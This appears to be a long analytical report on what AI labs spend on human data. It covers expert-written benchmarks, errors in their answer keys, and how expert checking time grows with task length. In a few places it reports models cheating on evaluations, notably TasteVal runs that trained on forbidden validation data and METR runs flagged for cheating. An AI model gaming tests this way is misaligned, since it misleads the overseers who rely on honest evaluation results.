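Depue expects labs to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. He argues that models improve as developers increase both their size and the data they train on, but the public internet holds only about 300 trillion tokens of useful human text. Reinforcement learning delayed the data shortage by letting labs train models on math and coding problems that software can grade, but labs are running low on hard ones. Much of what models still lack is in companies' private files or is unpublished knowledge of how to do a job, so labs will have to pay for it.

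He also expects each additional dataset to become more valuable as models improve. A system that can do 99% of a job still needs a person beside it, so the data that supplies the last 1% may be worth more than any lab would have paid before.

Growing from $7 billion to $100 billion in four years means nearly doubling every year. The tenfold rise that Depue calls "quite reasonable" would reach only $70 billion. Mercor has told investors that it expects its run rate to rise from $2 billion in June 2026 to $2.8 billion by the end of the year, which is almost exactly the pace needed to reach $100 billion. However, a company that is raising money has an incentive to project fast growth.

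The total would look less extraordinary next to spending on compute. Sacra reports that about $447.5 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments fall before 2031, or roughly $105 billion a year. The whole industry would spend about as much on data in 2030 as Anthropic alone has committed to spend in an average year. Depue's claim that labs should invest equally in data and compute is much stronger than his dollar forecast, and current spending gives it little support.

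The main argument against the forecast is that better models may need less human data. A model that generalized well could learn accounting and then work out a tax return without thousands of new tax tasks. Daniel Kang, Zhu's co-author, told The Verge that if the labs are right about where AI is heading, the need for human data should fall as performance rises. He sees the opposite happening, with labs buying ever more specialized datasets. Similarly, Contrary Research's *Surge AI* observes that the role of human data work changed at each stage of AI training but never disappeared. Depue accepts that a breakthrough in data efficiency is possible but thinks it is too unpredictable to plan around.

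Readers of his essay pointed out that many companies, such as banks and law firms, may refuse to sell what they know. One reader suggested that models could learn on the job inside a customer's own systems, without sending any data back to the lab. Another proposed simulating physical and biological systems to produce new data. Either approach would reduce what labs spend on experts, although building a trustworthy simulation also takes expert work.

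A data vendor can collapse even while total spending on data grows, because labs can switch suppliers or hire their own experts. Appen, an Australian vendor, was worth $4.3 billion in August 2020 and less than $130 million by late 2025. Five technology companies had supplied 80% of its revenue, so its fall is better evidence about the risk to any single vendor than about demand for data. Mercor depends even more heavily on one kind of customer, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026.

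Spending could double each year for another four years, but the evidence for this is a trend only a few years old and claims by companies that profit from the spending. Even if Depue is right, only part of the $100 billion in data spending would pay for expert work. His total includes licensed archives and other private datasets, and he suggests that labs could buy whole companies for their data. Mercor also expects to keep 56% of its revenue by 2030, up from 33% in the second quarter of 2026, which would leave experts a smaller share.

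## The cost of expert-written question sets

Question sets consist of specialist questions with an answer key or a rubric, and developers use them to measure what models can do. Of all human data, their costs are the easiest to trace, because the researchers who build them often publish how many people took part, what they were paid and how many questions were discarded. Costs range from under a dollar to $7,500 per question. The cheapest sets mostly reuse existing material or start from a model's drafts, while the most expensive one requires specialists to write new problems that current models can't solve.

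### Where the hours go

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organized Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions. They attracted nearly 1,000 contributors with prizes and the offer of co-authorship (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). Such recruitment takes organizers' time but few expert hours, and it gets harder as the field narrows. According to Scientific American, only a small group of people in the world could write problems for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems. Participants signed a nondisclosure agreement and communicated only through the messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned their email and learned the problems.

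Writing probably takes the most expert time. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to supply a question, a short answer and a detailed solution. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher several hours to solve and the hardest take days, so writing one is unlikely to be quick. Rubrics are also slow to write, but many tasks can share one. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rubric for summaries of legal cases took over 10 hours of expert effort. It was used for 100 cases, which averages about six minutes per case. Each reference summary, however, covers only one case, and a lawyer needs over 10 hours to summarize a complex one.

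Some builders avoid this cost by buying finished work. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that freelancers received an average of $41 per old work sample for the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects. The projects had taken an average of 29 hours, and the original clients had paid about $600 per project.

The next step is to test the drafts on current models, which takes few expert hours but determines how many of the hours already spent are wasted. An exact-answer question passed HLE's test only if every model on a panel answered it incorrectly, and a multiple-choice question passed only if all but one did. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

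Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each of the 13,000 surviving questions one to three reviews and suggested improvements. They didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. At five minutes per review, this round would have taken between 1,100 and 3,250 hours. A second round of approval reduced the set to 2,500 questions.

Solving a question independently takes longer than reviewing it. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists and skilled people from outside the field attempted the questions. The outsiders spent over 30 minutes per question on average, with full access to the web. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, which is good evidence that the questions need expertise. Timed human baselines add to the cost. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*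 offered participants $150 each for four and a half hours of problem solving, plus a shared prize pool of $10,000.

A second check takes much less time if the checker doesn't have to redo the work. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of finding relevant documents and images, annotating a question took 10 minutes and validating it took four, so validation added 40% to the time. But validators may cost more per hour. The legal experts who validated *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, earned about $40 to $60 an hour, while the annotators who built it earned $25 to $40.

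Builders also keep some questions private so that developers can't train on them. This takes little labor per question, but outsiders can't access most of the set. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI funded the set and has access to much of it, so Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from the company, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

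### What builders paid

HLE's $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but most earned nothing. One contributor reports on a personal page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, that they had 14 questions accepted and received $500 in total, about $36 per question.

The prizes cover only a fraction of what the labor would have cost at market rates. If each of the 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly took two hours to write, the writing took 26,000 hours, or about 10 hours per accepted question. At $138 an hour, the earlier estimate of what a lab pays for a specialist who earns Mercor's average wage, that is more than $1,400 per question. Academics did the work for much less, partly because they wanted to be co-authors, but a company that needs a new set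 every few months can't count on finding experts who will do the same.

Effective Altruism New Zealand's job advertisement *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* offered full-time FrontierMath contributors $2,000 a month plus at least $300 per question. Someone who wrote five of the easiest questions in a month would earn $3,500, which is $700 per question and about $22 an hour. For Tier 4, the hardest problems, the reward was $7,500 for each one that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve.

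In May 2025, 30 mathematicians spent two days trying to write math problems that would stump an AI model and produced only 10 that did, according to BroBible's *Artificial Intelligence Beat 30 Of The World's Best Mathematicians*. Assuming eight-hour days, each successful problem took 48 expert hours. The reward of $7,500 per problem therefore comes to about $156 an hour, close to the advertised rates for physicists.

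HealthBench's 262 physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), but neither source gives their hours or pay. If each criterion took four minutes, the work would have taken about 3,200 hours. ClinConsensus, a newer test of Chinese clinical cases, has 30 criteria for every case, three times HealthBench's average. At the same speed, writing them would take a physician two hours per case.

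The cheapest way to build a question set is to reuse existing questions. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports paying 38 experts $48,700 to screen 78,009 questions from Chinese university exams. The experts were graduate students with relevant training. Two of them reviewed each question, at about 31 cents per review, which buys 75 seconds of work at $15 an hour. A language model then expanded the questions into a bank of more than 220,000. Comparing the automatic grader with human judgments cost another $10,000.

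Builders of smaller legal sets also use little expert time. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how models advise laypeople on Chinese civil cases, two experts with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour. They spent seven hours each writing 72 example consultations, which guided the wording of the generated ones. Each expert also spent 15 hours reviewing 800 consultations by undergraduates, or just over a minute per consultation. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean legal test, GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers. Experts received about $75 for revising 20 items and evaluating 60 more, which the builders expected to take two and a half hours.

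| Question set | Cost per accepted question | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | $7,500 | Reward to the writer |
| HLE, at market rates | $1,400 (estimate) | Two hours of writing for each question that defeated the models |
| FrontierMath, easiest problems | $700 (estimate) | Writer's pay at five problems a month |
| ClinConsensus | $280 (estimate) | 30 criteria at four minutes each and $138 an hour |
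| HLE, as paid | $200 | Prizes only |
| HealthBench | $90 (estimate) | About 10 criteria at the same speed and price |
| LexPilot, expert-written examples | $3 (estimate) | Two experts' pay, if they shared the 72 examples |
| MRMR | $1.60 | 14 minutes of annotation and validation at $7 an hour |
| KoBLEX | $0.94 | Revising or evaluating one item |
| LLMEval-Fair | $0.62 | Screening one existing exam question |

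None of these figures includes the organizers' own time. The most expensive question costs about 12,000 times as much as the cheapest. Most of the gap comes from the time spent on each question. Hourly pay explains only a small part, since Tier 4's estimated $156 an hour is about 22 times MRMR's $7.

### Why rejection multiplies the cost

A builder pays for the questions that models solve as well as for those that go into the set. If a draft takes d hours, a share p of drafts is accepted, and each accepted question needs f more hours of review and revision, the expert hours per accepted question are:

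b = d/p + f

This b is the writing time in the formula for total expert hours. Suppose a draft takes five hours and finishing an accepted question takes four. If one draft in two is accepted, each accepted question takes 5/0.5 + 4 = 14 hours and costs about $1,900 at $138 an hour. If better models reduce the acceptance rate to one in ten, each one takes 5/0.1 + 4 = 54 hours and costs about $7,500, nearly four times as much, though it is neither longer nor more carefully made.

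Writers can save time by testing an idea before they work out the full solution. If they abandon each failed draft after two hours instead of five, an accepted question takes 11 hours at the higher acceptance rate and 27 at the lower one. Early testing therefore halves the time per accepted question when nine drafts in ten fail, but that time still rises as the acceptance rate falls.

HLE's contributors made 28 attempts for every question that reached the final public set, although some attempts may have been small changes to the same question. Most of the models on its panel were from 2024, so a builder using today's models would have to discard many more drafts.

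HLE and Tier 4 paid only for successful questions, so writers went unpaid for their failed attempts. A mathematician who expects nine problems in ten to fail will want a larger reward for the one that succeeds, or will stop taking part. Paying by the hour moves the risk to the question set's builder, who then has to watch for slow or careless writers.

### Errors in the answer key

Testing drafts on models and keeping only those the models fail also raises the share of questions with mistakes. A question with a wrong answer key looks hard because the grader marks correct answers as wrong. Suppose 5% of drafts have a wrong key and all of these are kept. They make up 10% of the remaining questions if half of all drafts are kept, but 50% if only a tenth are. Reviewers then have to find far more errors per question than they would in an ordinary exam.

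FutureHouse, a research organization, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using outside experts and its own literature-search agent. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research supported about half the answers and that the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that questions had to defeat frontier models.

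Phan and colleagues replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues argue that a lone reviewer can miss the evidence behind an answer, such as a decades-old paper that only another specialist knows. After two audits of 200 questions each and a round of corrections, they estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

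The paper's case for using several reviewers is convincing, but the original process was still flawed because reviewers could skip any solution that took more than five minutes to verify. Even by the paper's own figure, nearly one answer in five in these fields is in dispute.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) later checked the entire set in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. These counts don't give an error rate for the answer key, because some repairs affected only the worked solution and some uncertain questions needed expertise that the team lacked. Models scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed.

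More careful vetting doesn't guarantee an error-free answer key. Expert mathematicians vetted FrontierMath, but in June 2026 Epoch AI announced errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Seven of the 12 came from Tier 4, which had only 50 problems. If the writers were paid $7,500 for each of those seven, the removals discarded more than $50,000 of work.

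A second person who solves each question from scratch would catch many such errors. At two hours per question, this would have taken 5,000 hours for HLE and cost about $690,000, more than the whole prize pool. If the second person solves only the questions that the models have already failed, the check adds proportionally less time as more drafts are rejected, which is also when wrong keys are most common. In the worked example, a five-hour solution raises the total from 14 hours to 19 (36%) when half the drafts survive, and from 54 hours to 59 (9%) when one in ten survives.

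Solvers also make mistakes, so the budget must include somebody to settle disagreements. In HLE's own review, other experts upheld more than a quarter of the answers that a single dissenter would have flagged.

### Cost per month of useful life

A question set stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score near the top. An expensive set that stays useful for three years can therefore cost less per month than a cheap one that lasts three months.

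In the worked example, 300 questions cost about $580,000 if half the drafts are kept and $2.2 million if one in ten is. If the cheaper set lasts six months, it costs about $97,000 a month. The more expensive set would have to last about 23 months to match that monthly cost. Testing questions against current models doesn't ensure that they will last that long, because the next model may easily answer a question that today's best model gets wrong.

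The price of a question set has been a poor guide to how long it stays hard for models. The Remote Labor Index paid about $10,000 for its 240 old projects, and the top score in February 2026 was only 4%. The best model scored 30% on APEX-Agents, a Mercor test for which professionals wrote new tasks that take about two hours. But the Remote Labor Index saves money on writing and spends it on grading, since three people originally judged each output and the grading cost recurs with every new model.

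HLE has lasted longer than its builders expected, since they thought models could pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best text-only score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 40.4% about a year later, in tests by Zhai and colleagues. Spread over a two-year life, the prizes would cost about $21,000 a month, while writing the questions at market rates would cost $150,000 a month.

Errors in the answer key make it harder to tell when a question set can no longer measure progress. If experts dispute 15% of the answers, a score above 85% may mean that a model has learned the key's mistakes. The errors also make models look worse than they are. Correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised the best model's score by almost 8 points, as much as models had gained in three or four months.

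FrontierMath's Tier 4 would have cost $375,000 if all 50 original problems had earned the full reward. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a record score of 13%, set by GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model. The question set would cost about $31,000 a month if it stayed useful for one year, or about $10,000 a month if it stayed useful for three.

LLMEval-Fair is far cheaper. Over its 30 months of use, the cost of expert screening averaged about $1,600 a month. Each test draws 1,000 questions from the private bank, so a few leaked questions do little harm. However, nearly all models now score close to 90 out of 100, and adding exam questions of the same difficulty won't separate them.

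### Tests that need few experts

A question set made of unsolved problems needs no answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) includes 68 of 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Experts still have to choose the problems and state them correctly in Lean, but they don't have to solve them or read the proofs.

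Few fields have an automatic checker like Lean, and even mathematicians don't always use it. Nature reports that First Proof, another test of research mathematics, gave ten problems to four AI systems in 2026 and had specialists grade the answers. Specialists have more answers to grade for every new model tested this way.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) instead wrote questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the median time was 1.5 minutes. At that pace, the 1,260 answers took about 32 hours. At the $85 an hour that a lab might pay for a generalist, their time would cost about $2,700, or $5 for each of the 544 questions in the final set.

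Easy questions still need careful editing. The researchers wrote a family of four variants for each candidate question. They dropped 64 families because too few people solved the original question, and another 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers or unfaithful variants. That left 136 families of four questions each. Writing and auditing the questions probably cost far more than solving them, though the researchers don't report the time spent. But this work requires people who can spot an ambiguity, and they are much easier to find than research mathematicians.

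The set was almost saturated by the usual measure when it came out, with the top five models answering 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 63%. The stricter measure keeps the set useful for longer without new questions, but it requires more computing.

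Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misreading directions, made up 73% of the wrong answers. They matter in expert work too, since a model that misreads a chart can't be trusted with a medical or engineering report. Ordinary testers can look for these errors, so a lab can save its specialists for questions that only they can judge, such as whether the report's conclusion follows from the chart.

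## How checking time grows with the length of the task

Specialist questions with an answer key take minutes or hours to solve, but models now attempt jobs that would take a person days. Checking such a job may take days or only minutes, depending on whether the expert completes the task to set a baseline, grades the finished product, or reads the record of how the model worked.

A human baseline takes as long as the task, so the expert time it requires grows at least in proportion to task length. Grading time depends more on how much the work produces. A chemist can work for a month toward a one-page result, while a month of work on a merger can leave hundreds of pages for a second lawyer to read. The record of a model's work grows with the number of steps it takes, which may be fewer than a person would take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from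 the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explains that AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions.

### What makes the checking exponent high or low

The checking exponent β in h = a·T^β determines how much checking time, h, rises with task length, T. If tasks become ten times as long, checking takes ten times as long when β is 1 and about three times as long when β is 0.5.

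β is high when a serious error can hide anywhere in the product and the product grows with the work. An engineer who reviews a large code change has to read all of it, and can only read so fast. β is low when the result is short or when software can test it. Reviewers can also lower β by sampling, for example by reading ten clauses of every contract whatever its length, but they then miss more errors in the longer contracts.

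Some checking work, such as finding out what the client wanted, doesn't depend on the length of the task. Suppose a task of T hours takes h = f + g·T hours to check, where f is the preparation time and g is the checking time added by each hour of task length. The exponent at length T is then g·T/(f + g·T), which rises toward 1 as tasks get longer. With f = 1 and g = 0.12, it is 0.45 for a 6.7-hour task and 0.83 for a 40-hour one. An exponent measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

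β can't stay above 1 forever, because an expert can always redo the task and compare the results. Suppose checking takes 27% of the task's time at 6.7 hours, which is roughly what happened in GDPval. If β were 1.5, checking would take as long as the task itself at about 92 hours, and for anything longer the expert might as well start from scratch.

### GDPval: grading a day's work

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, is the most useful evidence because Patwardhan and colleagues report both task length and grading time. Professionals estimated that the 220 public tasks took an average of 404 minutes each, and other experts in the same occupations corrected estimates that looked wrong. Monitoring software recorded an average grading time of 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a given task, or 27% of the estimated time needed to do the task.

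Both numbers are less certain than they look. A summary table in the same paper gives the average length of these tasks as 9.5 hours, which would lower the ratio to 19%. The average time across all comparisons was only "over an hour", probably because graders already knew the request and its files when they came back to a task. For example, if a grader made three comparisons that averaged 65 minutes and the first took 109, the other two averaged about 43 minutes.

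Each model's 1,980 comparisons would take roughly 2,000 expert hours at an hour each, or about 3,600 if every comparison takes as long as a first one. A professional needs about 1,480 hours to do all 220 tasks once, so grading one model took more expert time than producing the human work it was compared with. At an hour per comparison, grading seven models would take about 14,000 hours. The real total may be lower, since graders sometimes ranked more than two products at once.

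Reviewing the tasks themselves takes additional expert time. At an average of five per task, the full set needed 6,600 reviews, or 6,600 hours if each took an hour. But OpenAI needs these reviews only once, whereas it needs graders again for every new model.

An automatic grader would remove most of the recurring expert time. GDPval's grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two graders choosing at random would agree half the time, so the automatic grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. It was also less reliable when grading capable OpenAI models, possibly because it was built on GPT-5 and models tend to favor their own answers. It often failed on 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which required internet access or a programming language it couldn't run.

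The human experts agreed with each other most when judging the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. As models improve, a lab may therefore need more judges per output even if tasks stay the same length.

Review time also decides whether a model is worth using. In one scenario, an expert lets the model try, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

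M + R + (1 − w)·T

M is the model's working time, R is the review time, and w is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the professional's. Since M is only a few minutes, the expert saves time if w is greater than R/T, or about 27%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and would have slowed the experts down, while GPT-5 won 39% and would have made them 1.12 times as fast. For a 40-hour task, the threshold would still be 27% if β is 1, but only 11% if β is 0.5. However, models won less often on longer tasks.

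### METR: timing people on software tasks

METR's experts spend their hours very differently. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI progress. They timed people on software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/T₅₀)^s)

Here T₅₀ is the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and s sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Software scored all the tasks, so grading took almost no expert time however long the task was. Nearly all the human time went into the baselines.

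People made over 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks, which take seconds, but in only 286 of 558 at the longer ones. Almost all the hours must have gone into the longer tasks, or about 4.5 hours per attempt and 8.8 hours per success. At the earlier price of $138 an hour, the 2,529 hours would have cost about $350,000. The researchers still had no human baseline for 21 tasks, so they estimated how long those would take.

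METR reuses its baselines for every model it tests, so the cost per model falls as it tests more models. But baselines for a new set of longer tasks are expensive. If each attempt at a task takes T hours, a share p of attempts succeeds, and the task needs n successes, experts spend about n·T/p hours on it. At METR's success rate of 51%, a hundred 40-hour tasks with three successes each would take about 23,400 hours and cost about $3.2 million. If people fail more often at longer tasks, the cost grows faster than task length.

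How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own coding problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's times come mostly from skilled people who are new to the project, while GDPval's professionals estimated times for work like their own, so eight hours in METR's data may correspond to one hour in GDPval's.

According to METR, an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, because a model attempts each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers then read the flagged runs. The share of runs that people read therefore depends on how many are flagged. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

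### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 METR was short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January, enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the new set as "now nearly saturated".

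| Model | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 | 5.3–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 | 8.5–55 |

The first two rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1*. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR and doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which also reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. According to METR's results page, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

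With so few long tasks, small changes can move the result a lot. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the models it discusses, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Many of these were cybersecurity and machine learning tasks, and labs can buy training data for those skills. The result also depends on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modeling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The first two rows of the table predate that correction.

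METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR also brought back human graders in the update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Software can't score such work reliably, so METR's staff must spend time both setting the task and judging each attempt. METR had previously found that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores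 it, which suggests that algorithmic scoring misses real faults.

### Tests of longer work

The Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects averaging 29 hours, requires 720 judgments per model if three people judge each of the 240 outputs. If each judgment took 109 minutes, as a first grading did in GDPval, grading one model would take about 1,300 expert hours. If checking time instead grew from GDPval's level in proportion to task length, the total would be about 5,600 hours.

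In PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, models try to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped write rubrics with 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so the researchers used a language model as the judge. On a few of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs had met only about 41% of the weighted criteria after 48 hours, so a full replication takes a person considerably longer.

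*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can plan research. The model proposes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next until it has used 40 hours on one graphics chip. Under the same rules, 24 experienced researchers attempted the eight tasks and worked a median of 67 hours each, or roughly 1,600 hours in total, plus 4 to 16 paid hours per person to read up on the field beforehand. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, while one by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing time.

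Checking these runs took few expert hours because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that software could score, usually in under 10 minutes. The 20 models each made six attempts at each task, for a total of about 960 runs. If an expert had graded each run in 27% of the time a person needed to do the task, grading would have taken about 17,000 hours, more than ten times as long as all the expert attempts combined.

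The score didn't reveal every problem, though. A model-based auditor checked the transcripts and logs of each run for cheating, and a person confirmed every case it flagged. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on data reserved for validation, which the task rules forbid. A grader who saw only the final product could easily have missed this. People spent little time reading because the auditor chose what they read, but they would have missed any violation it overlooked.

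### What the studies imply about β

Estimating β takes at least two task lengths with a checking time for each. MRMR, the test of finding relevant documents, supplies a short task, since writing a question took 10 minutes and validating it took four. For two studies, the exponent is:

β = ln(h₂/h₁) / ln(T₂/T₁)

The table applies this to MRMR, GDPval and PaperBench. The PaperBench rows use an assumed 100 hours for a person to do a full replication, and either 20 or 50 hours for the "tens of hours" of grading.

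| Comparison | Task length | Checking time | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRMR to GDPval, first grading | 10 minutes to 6.7 hours | 4 minutes to 1.8 hours | 0.89 |
| MRMR to GDPval, average grading | 10 minutes to 6.7 hours | 4 minutes to 1 hour | 0.73 |
| GDPval to PaperBench, fast grading | 6.7 to 100 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours | 0.89 |
| GDPval to PaperBench, slow grading | 6.7 to 100 hours | 1.8 to 50 hours | 1.23 |

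These estimates are weak evidence. Validating a question, choosing between two reports and scoring 416 criteria are different jobs, so part of the rise in checking time is unrelated to task length. The estimates also depend on whose time defines task length. If newcomers would need five times as long for GDPval's tasks as the professionals estimated, using the newcomers' time lowers the first row's exponent from 0.89 to 0.62.

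Researchers who build tests of very long tasks tend to choose work that software can grade, because grading by hand would be too slow. This selection also distorts the data on checking time, since researchers rarely measure how long the hardest cases take to check.

For work that people grade by hand, a β between 0.5 and 1 is a reasonable assumption. For work that software can score, β is close to 0, apart from the time spent looking for cheating. OpenAI could narrow the range with data it already has. GDPval's public tasks take from half an hour to 100 hours, and the monitoring software timed the graders, so OpenAI could estimate β directly by plotting grading time against task length within each occupation.

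The choice of β has little effect on the estimated checking time for a day-long task but a large effect for a month-long one. The next table extrapolates from GDPval's 1.8 hours to longer tasks.

| Task length | Checking hours if β = 0 | If β = 0.5 | If β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 hours (GDPval) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 1.8 | 4.4 | 10.8 |
| 67 hours (TasteVal) | 1.8 | 5.7 | 18 |
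| 167 hours (a working month) | 1.8 | 9.1 | 45 |

At $138 an hour, one judgment of a month-long task would cost about $250, $1,250 or $6,200, depending on β.

### How fast checking time could rise

If task length doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) in a year, and checking time grows by that factor raised to the power β. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, task length grows 6.9-fold a year, and checking time grows 6.9-fold if β is 1 and 2.6-fold if β is 0.5.

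| Doubling time | Basis | Yearly growth in task length, and in checking time if β = 1 | Yearly growth in checking time if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 3.6× | 1.9× |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 6.9× | 2.6× |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 10× | 3.2× |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 17× | 4.1× |

The doubling time of 3.6 months comes from Faisal. It raises the estimated growth in task length from about 7-fold to 10-fold a year, but this is slower than the 89-day doubling time METR estimated in January for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, also put growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand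 so quickly. The November figure shows no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

The growth rate of the models' time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the 6.9-fold figure between about 5.8 and 8.5. But accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks are longer than they seem, and the doubling time could change.

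Past growth may also have been unusually easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so part of the growth since then came from this easier range. On the other hand, AI now speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured this on a general index of capabilities, so it doesn't translate directly into a new doubling time for task length.

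Experts may have to check shorter tasks than METR's horizons would lead us to expect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the extrapolated horizons from a general capability index. But if real work is lagging this far behind, checking time in everyday use will rise more slowly than the table shows, though the labs' hardest training tasks and tests may still follow METR's pace.

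At that pace, a lab with a fixed number of expert hours has to check fewer outputs. If checking time rises tenfold in a year and nothing else changes, a lab whose experts checked 1% of outputs can check only 0.1%. If β is 0.5, checking time rises about threefold, and the lab can still check about 0.3%. AI assistance could offset some of this drop by helping experts check faster.

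## How fast people can review code, text and proofs

The speed at which programmers, editors and mathematicians checked each other's work before AI shows how much AI output an expert can check without AI help. In an hour, a careful programmer reads about 300 lines of code, and a reviser checks about 1,000 words of translation. Computers can now do nearly all the checking for mathematical proofs and some properties of software, so people need to read only the statement being proved.

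### Code

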